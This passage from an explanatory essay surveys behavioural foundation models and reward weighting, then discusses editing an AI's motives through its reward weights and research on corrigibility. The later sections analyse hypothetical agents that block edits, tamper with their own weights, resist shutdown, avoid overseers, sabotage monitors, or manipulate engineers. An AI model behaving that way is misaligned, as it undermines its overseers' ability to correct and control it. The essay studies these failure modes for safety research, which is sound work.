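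These changes reduced performance most on reward tasks. In simulation, the deployable model earned 25.9 per cent less reward than an idealized version that had full information and a fixed, known body. Its performance was only 2.5 per cent worse at copying motions and 10.7 per cent worse at reaching poses. Li and colleagues attribute the larger loss partly to their reward functions, which gave credit in few situations, so small errors greatly reduced the reward. They did not compare either version with agents trained on each reward, so the full loss from not training for the task is unknown.

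The calculation of z was another weak point. It uses a random sample of stored situations, so repeating it for the same reward can select a different policy. For one reward, a few of the resulting policies performed very poorly.

On the physical robot, rewards for speed, wrist height and pelvis height made it walk, raise its arms, crouch and sit. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. One arm-raising reward produced several behaviours, depending on the sample. Li and colleagues present this as useful variety, but it also means that the reward alone does not determine what the robot will do. As with the boxes, the evidence on hardware consists of demonstrations, without success rates.

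When the researchers bolted a 4-kilogram weight to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. They left the network unchanged and searched for a better vector z by trial and error, after which the robot stood for more than 15 seconds. The network could already produce a policy that coped with the weight, but the original z had not selected it.

### Rewards that do not get through

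*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as one that gives near-optimal policies for any reward with little or no extra computation. This definition is more a goal than a description of existing systems.

An agent can't represent a reward that depends on something its features leave out. BFM-Zero computes B from the robot's body alone, so it has no vector for "the door is open" or "the cube is on the shelf". I-BFM can represent rewards about boxes because its designers added the box's position, movement and contact with the hands before training. The target distances that Barreto and colleagues gave their robot arm served the same purpose.

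The agent can represent other rewards only in distorted form. Averaging B(s) × r(s) finds the weights that best reproduce the reward across stored situations, by least squares. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that if only a few stored situations earn a high reward, a fit can be badly wrong about those few and still have a low total error, because it is accurate for all the others. The agent then pursues a reward that is missing its most important part.

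An approximate reward does no harm if it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Tu and colleagues proved that the loss in performance is at most the largest error in the approximate reward times the difference between the situations the agent visits and those the best policy would visit. The bound is zero when the agent visits the same situations as the best policy.

The remedy starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it so that high-reward situations stand out. This takes about a second and leaves the network unchanged. It improved performance on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks for a model trained with Meta Motivo's method, and crawling was among the tasks that improved most. Since the policies did not change, some of the shortfall against task-specific training must have come from the translation of rewards into vectors.

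In a maze task, a related method's success rate fell from 74.3 per cent with 50 features to 9.2 per cent with 500. Tu and colleagues kept the number of scored situations fixed, so with 500 features there were ten times as many weights to estimate from the same data. With the adjustment, success stayed between 79 and 88 per cent for every number of features tested. On a set of nine navigation and manipulation tasks, however, the adjustment raised the average for forward-backward agents only from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent.

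These agents are also limited by their training data. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo struggles with tasks unlike the recordings it was trained on, including movements on the ground. They had removed recordings that involved objects. Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, likewise say that their models' range of behaviour depends on the motions used in training. A reward for crawling may be easy to express in terms of body height and speed, but the calculation can only select among policies the network has learned.

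### Numbers without labels

In the lever example, (2, 0.5) clearly means that the agent values salt four times as much as juice. But the vectors in BFM-Zero and P-BFM contain 256 numbers, and no entry stands for a particular quantity such as arm height or speed.

This follows from how the features are learned. Training constrains only the products of F and B, which stay the same if the F and B vectors and z are all rotated by the same angle. Rotating the lever agent's vectors by 45 degrees turns its index vector from (2, 0.5) into (1.06, 1.77). The agent predicts the same outcomes and makes the same choices, but the first number is now proportional to the worth of salt minus the worth of juice, and the second to the worth of salt plus the worth of juice. Training doesn't favour the original version, in which each number gives the worth of one outcome.

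To make salt unpleasant again, with a weight of −1, someone would change one number in the original vector. In the rotated vector, they would need to know the rotation and change both numbers, to −1.06 and −0.35. Raising only the second number to make the agent want more salt would also increase its desire for juice by the same amount. With 256 learned features, there may be no rotation that gives every entry a plain meaning.

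Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Latent Jacobian Steer*. They wanted the frozen BFM-Zero network to do things its rewards could not describe, such as lifting a shutter and ducking under it. They first searched directly over the vector's 256 numbers, but none of ten runs lifted the shutter. They succeeded by proposing changes to the robot's 29 joint positions, calculating which change to the vector would come closest to producing each one, and testing the candidates in simulation. They had to repeat the calculation as the robot moved, because the effect of changing an entry depends on the robot's situation.

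Li and colleagues nevertheless call BFM-Zero's vectors interpretable. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, similar styles of movement lay close together, and a vector halfway between two others produced an intermediate movement. This arrangement helps people find movements the robot can make. It can show that a vector is near others that produce dancing, but not how much weight the vector gives to speed or balance.

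An engineer could read the vector z more directly, because multiplying it by a situation's features gives the reward it implies for that situation. Scoring a thousand example situations this way would show which ones the robot would seek, but it would reveal only preferences about situations someone had thought to include. The vector also doesn't record the reward it came from, and two rewards that differ only in something the features miss produce the same vector.

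Editing the rewards is easier than editing individual entries of the vector. Before scaling, the vector for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their vectors, so an engineer can add a reward for raised arms to one for walking. The models then usually rescale the result to a fixed length, which keeps the vector's direction but means that the size of a single entry does not show how strongly the robot pursues any goal.

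The vector z also covers only part of what BFM-Zero's policy was trained to maximize. The full objective was F · z plus two other terms, one for moving like the human recordings and one for avoiding things such as joint positions that could damage the robot. The effects of these two terms are built into the trained policy. An engineer can make the robot walk or sit by changing z, but removing its tendency to move like a person would take further training.

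## Editing an AI's motives through its reward weights

BFM-Zero's behaviour depends on 256 numbers, none of which stands for balance or speed on its own. In 2021, Steven Byrnes proposed a design whose numbers would have plain meanings from the start. His essay, *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future kind of AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He described the essay as brainstorming and ran no experiments.

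### One value output for each part of the reward

Byrnes expects designers to reward an AGI for several different things, such as finishing a task and winning a person's approval. An ordinary agent receives only the sum of these rewards, but in his design the agent receives each one separately and learns to predict it with the usual temporal-difference rule. The agent adds up the predictions when it compares plans.

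Suppose plan A has a predicted value of 2 for the task and 5 for approval, and plan B has 4 for the task and 0 for approval. With both weights set to 1, the totals are 7 and 4, so the agent picks A. An engineer who looks at the components can see that the agent prefers A because of approval. If she sets the approval weight to zero, the totals become 2 and 4, and the agent picks B on its next choice. An agent that stored only the totals would keep picking A until new experience lowered A's value.

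A smaller edit might not change the agent's choice. A's total is 2 + 5w, where w is the approval weight, so the agent prefers A whenever w is above 0.4. It would still choose A if the engineer halved the weight from 1 to 0.5.

To show why slow changes of motive matter, Byrnes imagines a person who suddenly stops enjoying the respect of people they admire. They would soon stop telling jokes, because the laughter would no longer please them, but they might keep watching football for much longer without realizing they had taken it up to fit in. Byrnes thinks an AGI's motives should change as promptly as a car's wheels respond to steering, since engineers may be making the change for safety and retraining could take a year or more. He estimates that predicting 20 components instead of one total would add only a few per cent to the computation, because the outputs are a tiny part of a large network.

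Several readers replied that researchers had already built such systems, and one pointed to successor features. The mathematics is the same, with the reward components as the outcome features and every weight starting at 1. Another reader mentioned OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Its network had extra outputs that predicted particular things, but OpenAI used them mostly for diagnosis, so they provided the inspection Byrnes proposed without the control.

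A third reader objected that model-based agents already adjust at once. Byrnes answered that "model-based" covers many different designs. Some planners, such as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero, look only a few steps ahead and use a stored value for everything after that. If approval arrived after the last step such a planner considered, the stored value would still include it, and the planner would keep pursuing approval after the edit.

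### Whether several rewards are more than one

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make a broader case for keeping rewards separate. They were responding to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximizing a reward could give rise to every ability associated with intelligence. Silver and his co-authors treat reward as a single number, which they argue can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

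This is correct for any fixed weights. An agent trained on the sum of task and approval would pick plan A, just as Byrnes's agent does. Byrnes acknowledges that his design makes the same choices as an ordinary one until somebody changes the weights. The same is true of more complicated rules for combining the components, because any fixed rule that turns them into one score defines a single objective. The separate values are useful when someone wants to inspect them or change the rule.

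Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided plans is always worth 5 or more. The balanced plan is always worth 4, so no choice of weights selects it, although many people would. A weighted sum also can't express a strict priority. If safety has a weight of 1,000 and speed has a weight of 1, then 1,001 units of speed outweigh one unit of safety.

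Byrnes suggests that an agent could instead rate each plan by its lowest component, which would select the balanced plan. Over a series of choices, the agent also has to keep track of what it has already received. Suppose it has earned 4 for the task and nothing for approval, and can now add either 3 of each or 5 of approval alone. Adding 5 of approval brings its totals to 4 and 5, which is better by this rule than 7 and 3. An agent that looked only at future rewards would wrongly choose 3 of each, because the lowest component of that option is 3 and the other's is 0.

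Vamplew and colleagues see the practical benefit as a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent learns good policies for many possible trade-offs, a person or program selects one, and a reviewer later checks the results and changes the trade-off if necessary. Their example is an automated factory where a parrot gets loose. The system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, so it should shut down safely or ask a person. If it has to act immediately, it should report the trade-off it made so that someone can correct it. This approach requires more learning than Byrnes's design, because the agent has to learn many policies as well as many values. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they could not follow.

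### What an edit leaves in place

An edit can change only the weights of components that designers separated before training. Byrnes imagines one reward for following the command a programmer gave yesterday and another for following last week's. If the designers had recorded both as "following commands", they could not cancel last week's command without also cancelling yesterday's. Components can also overlap. If the person who scores the task gives higher marks to work that flatters them, part of plan A's 2 points for the task comes from approval, and setting the approval weight to zero does not remove it.

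The agent may also seek approval as a means to something else. Suppose it has learned that people who approve of it give it more computing time, which helps it finish tasks. It will then seek approval even when the reward weight on approval is zero, because the task component correctly includes approval's contribution to finishing tasks.

For the same reason, the components show which reward a plan serves but not how the plan earns it. Byrnes wants to know whether an AGI's current thought is part of a plan to sabotage the tools that monitor it, but if sabotage would speed up the task, the thought would just have a high task value. Byrnes does not claim to have solved this problem, and hopes only to make the value function at least slightly useful for understanding the system.

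The stored predictions are also based on the agent's old behaviour, which is why they misled it at the two doors. After the edit, plan A's stored task value is still based on the agent seeking approval along the way, even if it would now work on the task instead. An engineer who read the components at that point would get outdated information about what the agent would do.

Byrnes's design changes how the agent evaluates plans, but not how it generates them. The policy generates the plans, and it still learns from the total reward. After an edit, the agent would therefore still generate approval-seeking plans, and might sometimes act on them out of habit. Byrnes thinks splitting the policy by component as well would take several times as much computation.

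Byrnes argues that editing the values is probably enough. He thinks AGIs are really dangerous only when they devise clever new plans that their programmers did not think of. While planning this way, an agent would almost certainly check each idea against its value function, at least if it is built like a brain. After the edit, the old ideas would be unappealing, so the agent would not act on them.

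Editing the reward weights changes what an agent does only if it consults its values before acting, which well-practised rats do not always seem to do. An AI could also have a simple, familiar harmful routine, such as exaggerating its results in every report, and might carry it out without evaluating it. The policy also limits which plans the agent evaluates. If it proposes only plans that used to win approval, the agent can use its edited values only to choose among those, even if a better plan exists.

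### Language models with weights in the prompt

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as people would. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses a separate scorer for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The researchers start each prompt with the weights, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model on the weighted sum of the scores. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

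This model has one value output per objective, as Byrnes proposed, but uses those outputs only in training. Only the policy runs when the model writes an answer, so reweighting the value outputs then would have no effect. Users can change the model's behaviour through the prompt because it was trained with many different weights. It is therefore closer to a universal value function, which generalizes from the weights used in training, than to an agent that multiplies stored predictions by new weights.

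The weights affect the answers. When the researchers asked which animals a person could hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The model also responded to weights for a pair of objectives it had not trained on. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the original Llama model's scores on the same prompts.

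How well a model follows its reward weights depends on which weights it was trained on. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but with humour and helpfulness the range of answers collapsed. Lee and colleagues therefore used a second program to steer training towards the weights the model was currently handling worst. For harmlessness and helpfulness on one dataset, their method's lowest weighted score at any setting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. On summaries, a competing method did better on this measure. The two objectives there were nearly independent, with little to trade off, and changing the weights often gave summaries that were no better on either objective.

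The labels are also less informative than they look. Lee and colleagues define each objective by its reward model, and their humour model tends to favour brief, casual replies, so a user who asks for more humour gets more of whatever that model rewards. When the researchers scored the same answers with different reward models, their own method stayed ahead, but the results of a rival method, Rewards-in-Context, fell sharply. Rewards-in-Context had trained well with the original reward models, and the researchers took the drop as a sign that it had fitted those particular models.

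In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model follows its reward weights. They tested eleven settings, from all the weight on one objective to all on the other, and calculated the rank correlation between weights and scores, where 1 means the two were in exactly the same order. The correlation for their model was 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. For Rewards-in-Context it was 0.78 and 0.91 respectively.

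He and colleagues describe this as significantly better than all the alternatives, but training a separate model for each setting also scored 1.00, although on only five settings. The measure is also easy to do well on, because a model can get the order right while barely changing its behaviour. Their model also did better on a separate measure of how widely the scores spread. Reward models did all the scoring, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human judges would give stronger evidence.

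The model also handled weights it had not been trained on, without an obvious loss of quality. However, those weights lay between ones used in training, which included both extremes, so the test does not show what would happen if someone added a new objective.

He and colleagues also tested a simulated fisherman who can either fish or gather wood. When they trained ordinary agents on the weighted sum, one for each of nine settings, one activity often crowded out the other. We should expect this from a weighted sum. Suppose each of ten hours yields either one fish or one log, and the weights are 0.6 for fish and 0.4 for wood. Fishing all day earns 6, splitting the day equally earns 5, and gathering wood all day earns 4. Fishing all day is best, and it remains best if the weight for fish rises to 0.9. If the original weights are swapped, gathering wood all day becomes best.

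He and colleagues got smoother control by adding a penalty when the rewards strayed too far from the weights. With this method, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 mean roughly six fish for every four logs, whereas in a weighted sum they mean that a fish is worth one and a half logs. Both readings are reasonable, but an engineer who confused them could make a small edit that completely changes the behaviour, or a large edit that doesn't change it at all.

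None of these papers describes a frontier developer's released model whose reward weights anyone can change at run time. The closest is MO-ODPO, a 2025 method that its developers built on PaLM 2, a Google language model. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Llama 2, the model's answers hardly varied with the weights. MO-ODPO's developers had trained a larger model for longer, which may explain the difference in results. The lack of an example here is weak evidence about current practice, because a company could use adjustable reward weights without saying so publicly. Companies' technical documents would be a better place to look than research papers on training methods.

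### Who sets the weights

A weight that makes a harmful motive easy to remove also makes a good one easy to reverse, much as sodium loss reversed the rats' response to the salt lever. Suppose an AI predicts damage in order to avoid it. Plan C causes 3 units of damage, plan D causes none, and damage has a weight of −1, so the AI prefers D. If someone changes the weight to 1, the AI prefers C and can use what it has learned about avoiding damage to find the plans that cause the most.

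The language models allow a narrower range of weights. Lee and colleagues use weights that are never negative and add up to 1, as do *Meta-Aligner* (2026) and *Preference Orchestrator* (2025). A user can therefore set the weight on harmlessness to zero but cannot make it negative, which would reward harm itself. A weight of zero may still be dangerous. One of Lee and colleagues' example prompts asks how to make a bomb, and it mentions harmlessness only in a few words at the start, which anyone writing the prompt could change.

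A developer could add the weights itself and remove any that a user typed. But then the developer needs a way to choose weights for each request, and may use a program to do it. According to Lee and colleagues, *Preference Orchestrator* predicts suitable weights from the prompt. Users then don't have to choose numbers, but someone who learned how wording affects the program's predictions could influence the weights without setting them directly.

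### Whether an agent would protect its weights

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) worry in *Corrigibility* that a sufficiently capable agent would interfere with edits to its motives. An agent that is trying to maximize something will usually get more of it by continuing to try, so it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different one. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. Such an agent would also not deceive its programmers, would repair its safety measures or report that they had broken, and would make sure that any new agents it built were corrigible too.

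Whether this applies to an agent with reward weights depends on how it judges the future. Suppose an engineer is about to remove approval from the reward of the agent that prefers plan A. The agent can let her do it, block the edit, or raise both of its weights to 10. The table gives the value of each option to three kinds of planner.

| How the planner judges the future | Allow the edit | Block the edit | Raise both weights to 10 |
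|---|---|---|---|
| By the weights in force at the time | 4 | 7 | 70 |
| By today's weights, expecting its later choices to change | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| By today's weights, expecting its later choices to stay the same | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A planner that maximizes whatever reward it will receive would tamper with its own weights, because plan A would then bring 70. A planner that evaluates plans with its current weights gains nothing by raising them. But if it predicts that it would choose plan B after the engineer's edit, it has a reason to block the edit, because that choice is a loss of 3 by its current weights. If it ignores the edit's effect on its later choices, it has no reason to interfere.

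Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed the same three cases in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and each kind of object has a reward weight of 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the weights start out rewarding rocks. The agent can flip the weights by stepping on certain squares, and a user corrects them when the agent passes. In theory, an agent that maximizes the reward it will receive sets both weights to 1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its current weights and foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses its current weights but ignores the correction when planning passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as the designers intended.

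These conclusions describe ideal agents in a small grid and rest on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state. One is that the weights affect the world only through the agent's choices. If others could see the weights, the agent might change them to persuade people that it was willing to cooperate.

A plain successor-feature agent resembles the planner in the bottom row of the table. It values each stored policy as though it would follow that policy from then on. It does not predict its own future weights, so it cannot take into account that a visit to the engineer will change its motives.

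The agent could still learn from experience to avoid the engineer. Suppose two routes lead to a room with a salt lever and a juice lever. On one route, an engineer changes the agent's weights from (−1, 0.5) to (2, 0.5) and switches on a visible light. The agent then presses for salt, and the engineer restores the old weights before the next run. If the agent updates its predictions from what it actually does next, it learns that the engineer's route leads to 0.9 units of salt and the other to 0.9 units of juice. Under its usual weights, the routes are worth −0.9 and 0.45, so it starts to avoid the engineer without knowing what she does.

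An agent that learned its predictions for a fixed juice-seeking policy, as a Horde demon could, would predict juice on both routes and have no reason to prefer either. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two standard algorithms. SARSA learns from the action the agent takes next, and some versions of it may naturally take later corrections into account. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action, whether or not the agent takes it, and may naturally ignore later corrections. The update rule could therefore affect whether an agent accepts edits, even if its designers chose the rule for speed or stability.

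An agent that doesn't resist edits to its reward weights lets its engineer change them, but it also fails to guard against bad edits, such as a thief's. Everitt and colleagues say that the better design depends on whether protecting the reward from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

### Making an agent indifferent to the edit

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalizing the agent for blocking edits, because the agent would still want to prevent the edit and would have a reason to look for methods the penalty did not cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

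A more promising approach is to compensate the agent. In the middle row of the table, the agent loses 3 if it allows the edit. If it received 3 in return, allowing and blocking the edit would both be worth 7, and it would have no reason to give up any reward to stop the engineer. Researchers call this utility indifference. *Human Control* (2023) describes a version for shutdown, with one utility function for normal work, another for shutting down, and a carefully tuned compensation term that gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

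Soares and colleagues proved that an agent's reward for shutting down must be neither too low nor too high. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for normal work, and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is 2, the agent expects 6, so it would give up 1 to disable the button and get 9. If the reward for shutting down is 20, the agent expects 15 and can raise this to 20 by making sure that someone presses the button, perhaps by behaving badly. If the reward for shutting down is 10, the agent gains nothing by doing either.

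*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes another way for this balance to fail. If an agent's reward for shutting down equals whatever it would have expected once it had reached the button, it may still avoid the button. In the example with plans A and B, suppose that going past the engineer's desk takes time and lowers the value of plan A from 7 to 6. Extra reward that makes up only for the edit brings the agent back to 6, so it still prefers a route that avoids the desk and keeps the 7. The proposed repair is to give the agent what it would have received by avoiding shutdown, which here is 7. The reward then depends on how well the designers, or the agent, can estimate what would have happened otherwise.

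Another weakness is that editing an agent's weights may not change the other agents it has built. Soares and colleagues require that an agent build new agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, but *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that the designs they examined do not meet this condition. In the same way, an agent might accept an edit to its own approval weight after giving part of its work to a helper program with the old weights, and the helper would go on seeking approval.

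*Absolutist AI* (2023) said corrigibility research had reached "something of an impasse", because a designer can hardly ever get the balance exactly right. It proposes an agent that would prefer to keep running but recognizes duties to obey the shutdown button and not to interfere with it. The agent would still look for loopholes, so designers would have to specify the duties precisely and train them in reliably. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. It also argues that an earlier method for making agents ignore interruptions works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. A plain successor-feature agent can satisfy that condition, but a planner that models its own weights cannot.

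An agent could also treat its weights as evidence about what people want instead of as its final goal. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues expect such an agent to visit the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. But the agent would ignore a correction that it wrongly judged to be uninformative, and it might interrogate the user by force to get more information.

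Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about goals is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown. In their example, an agent tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly objects that a well-known result, in which an uncertain agent accepts shutdown, assumes the agent is already trying to do what a person wants.

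An agent that keeps learning from people's corrections may also try to influence those people. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* warns that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into approving changes that remove obstacles to a higher score. In Byrnes's design, that could mean persuading the engineer to restore the approval weight.
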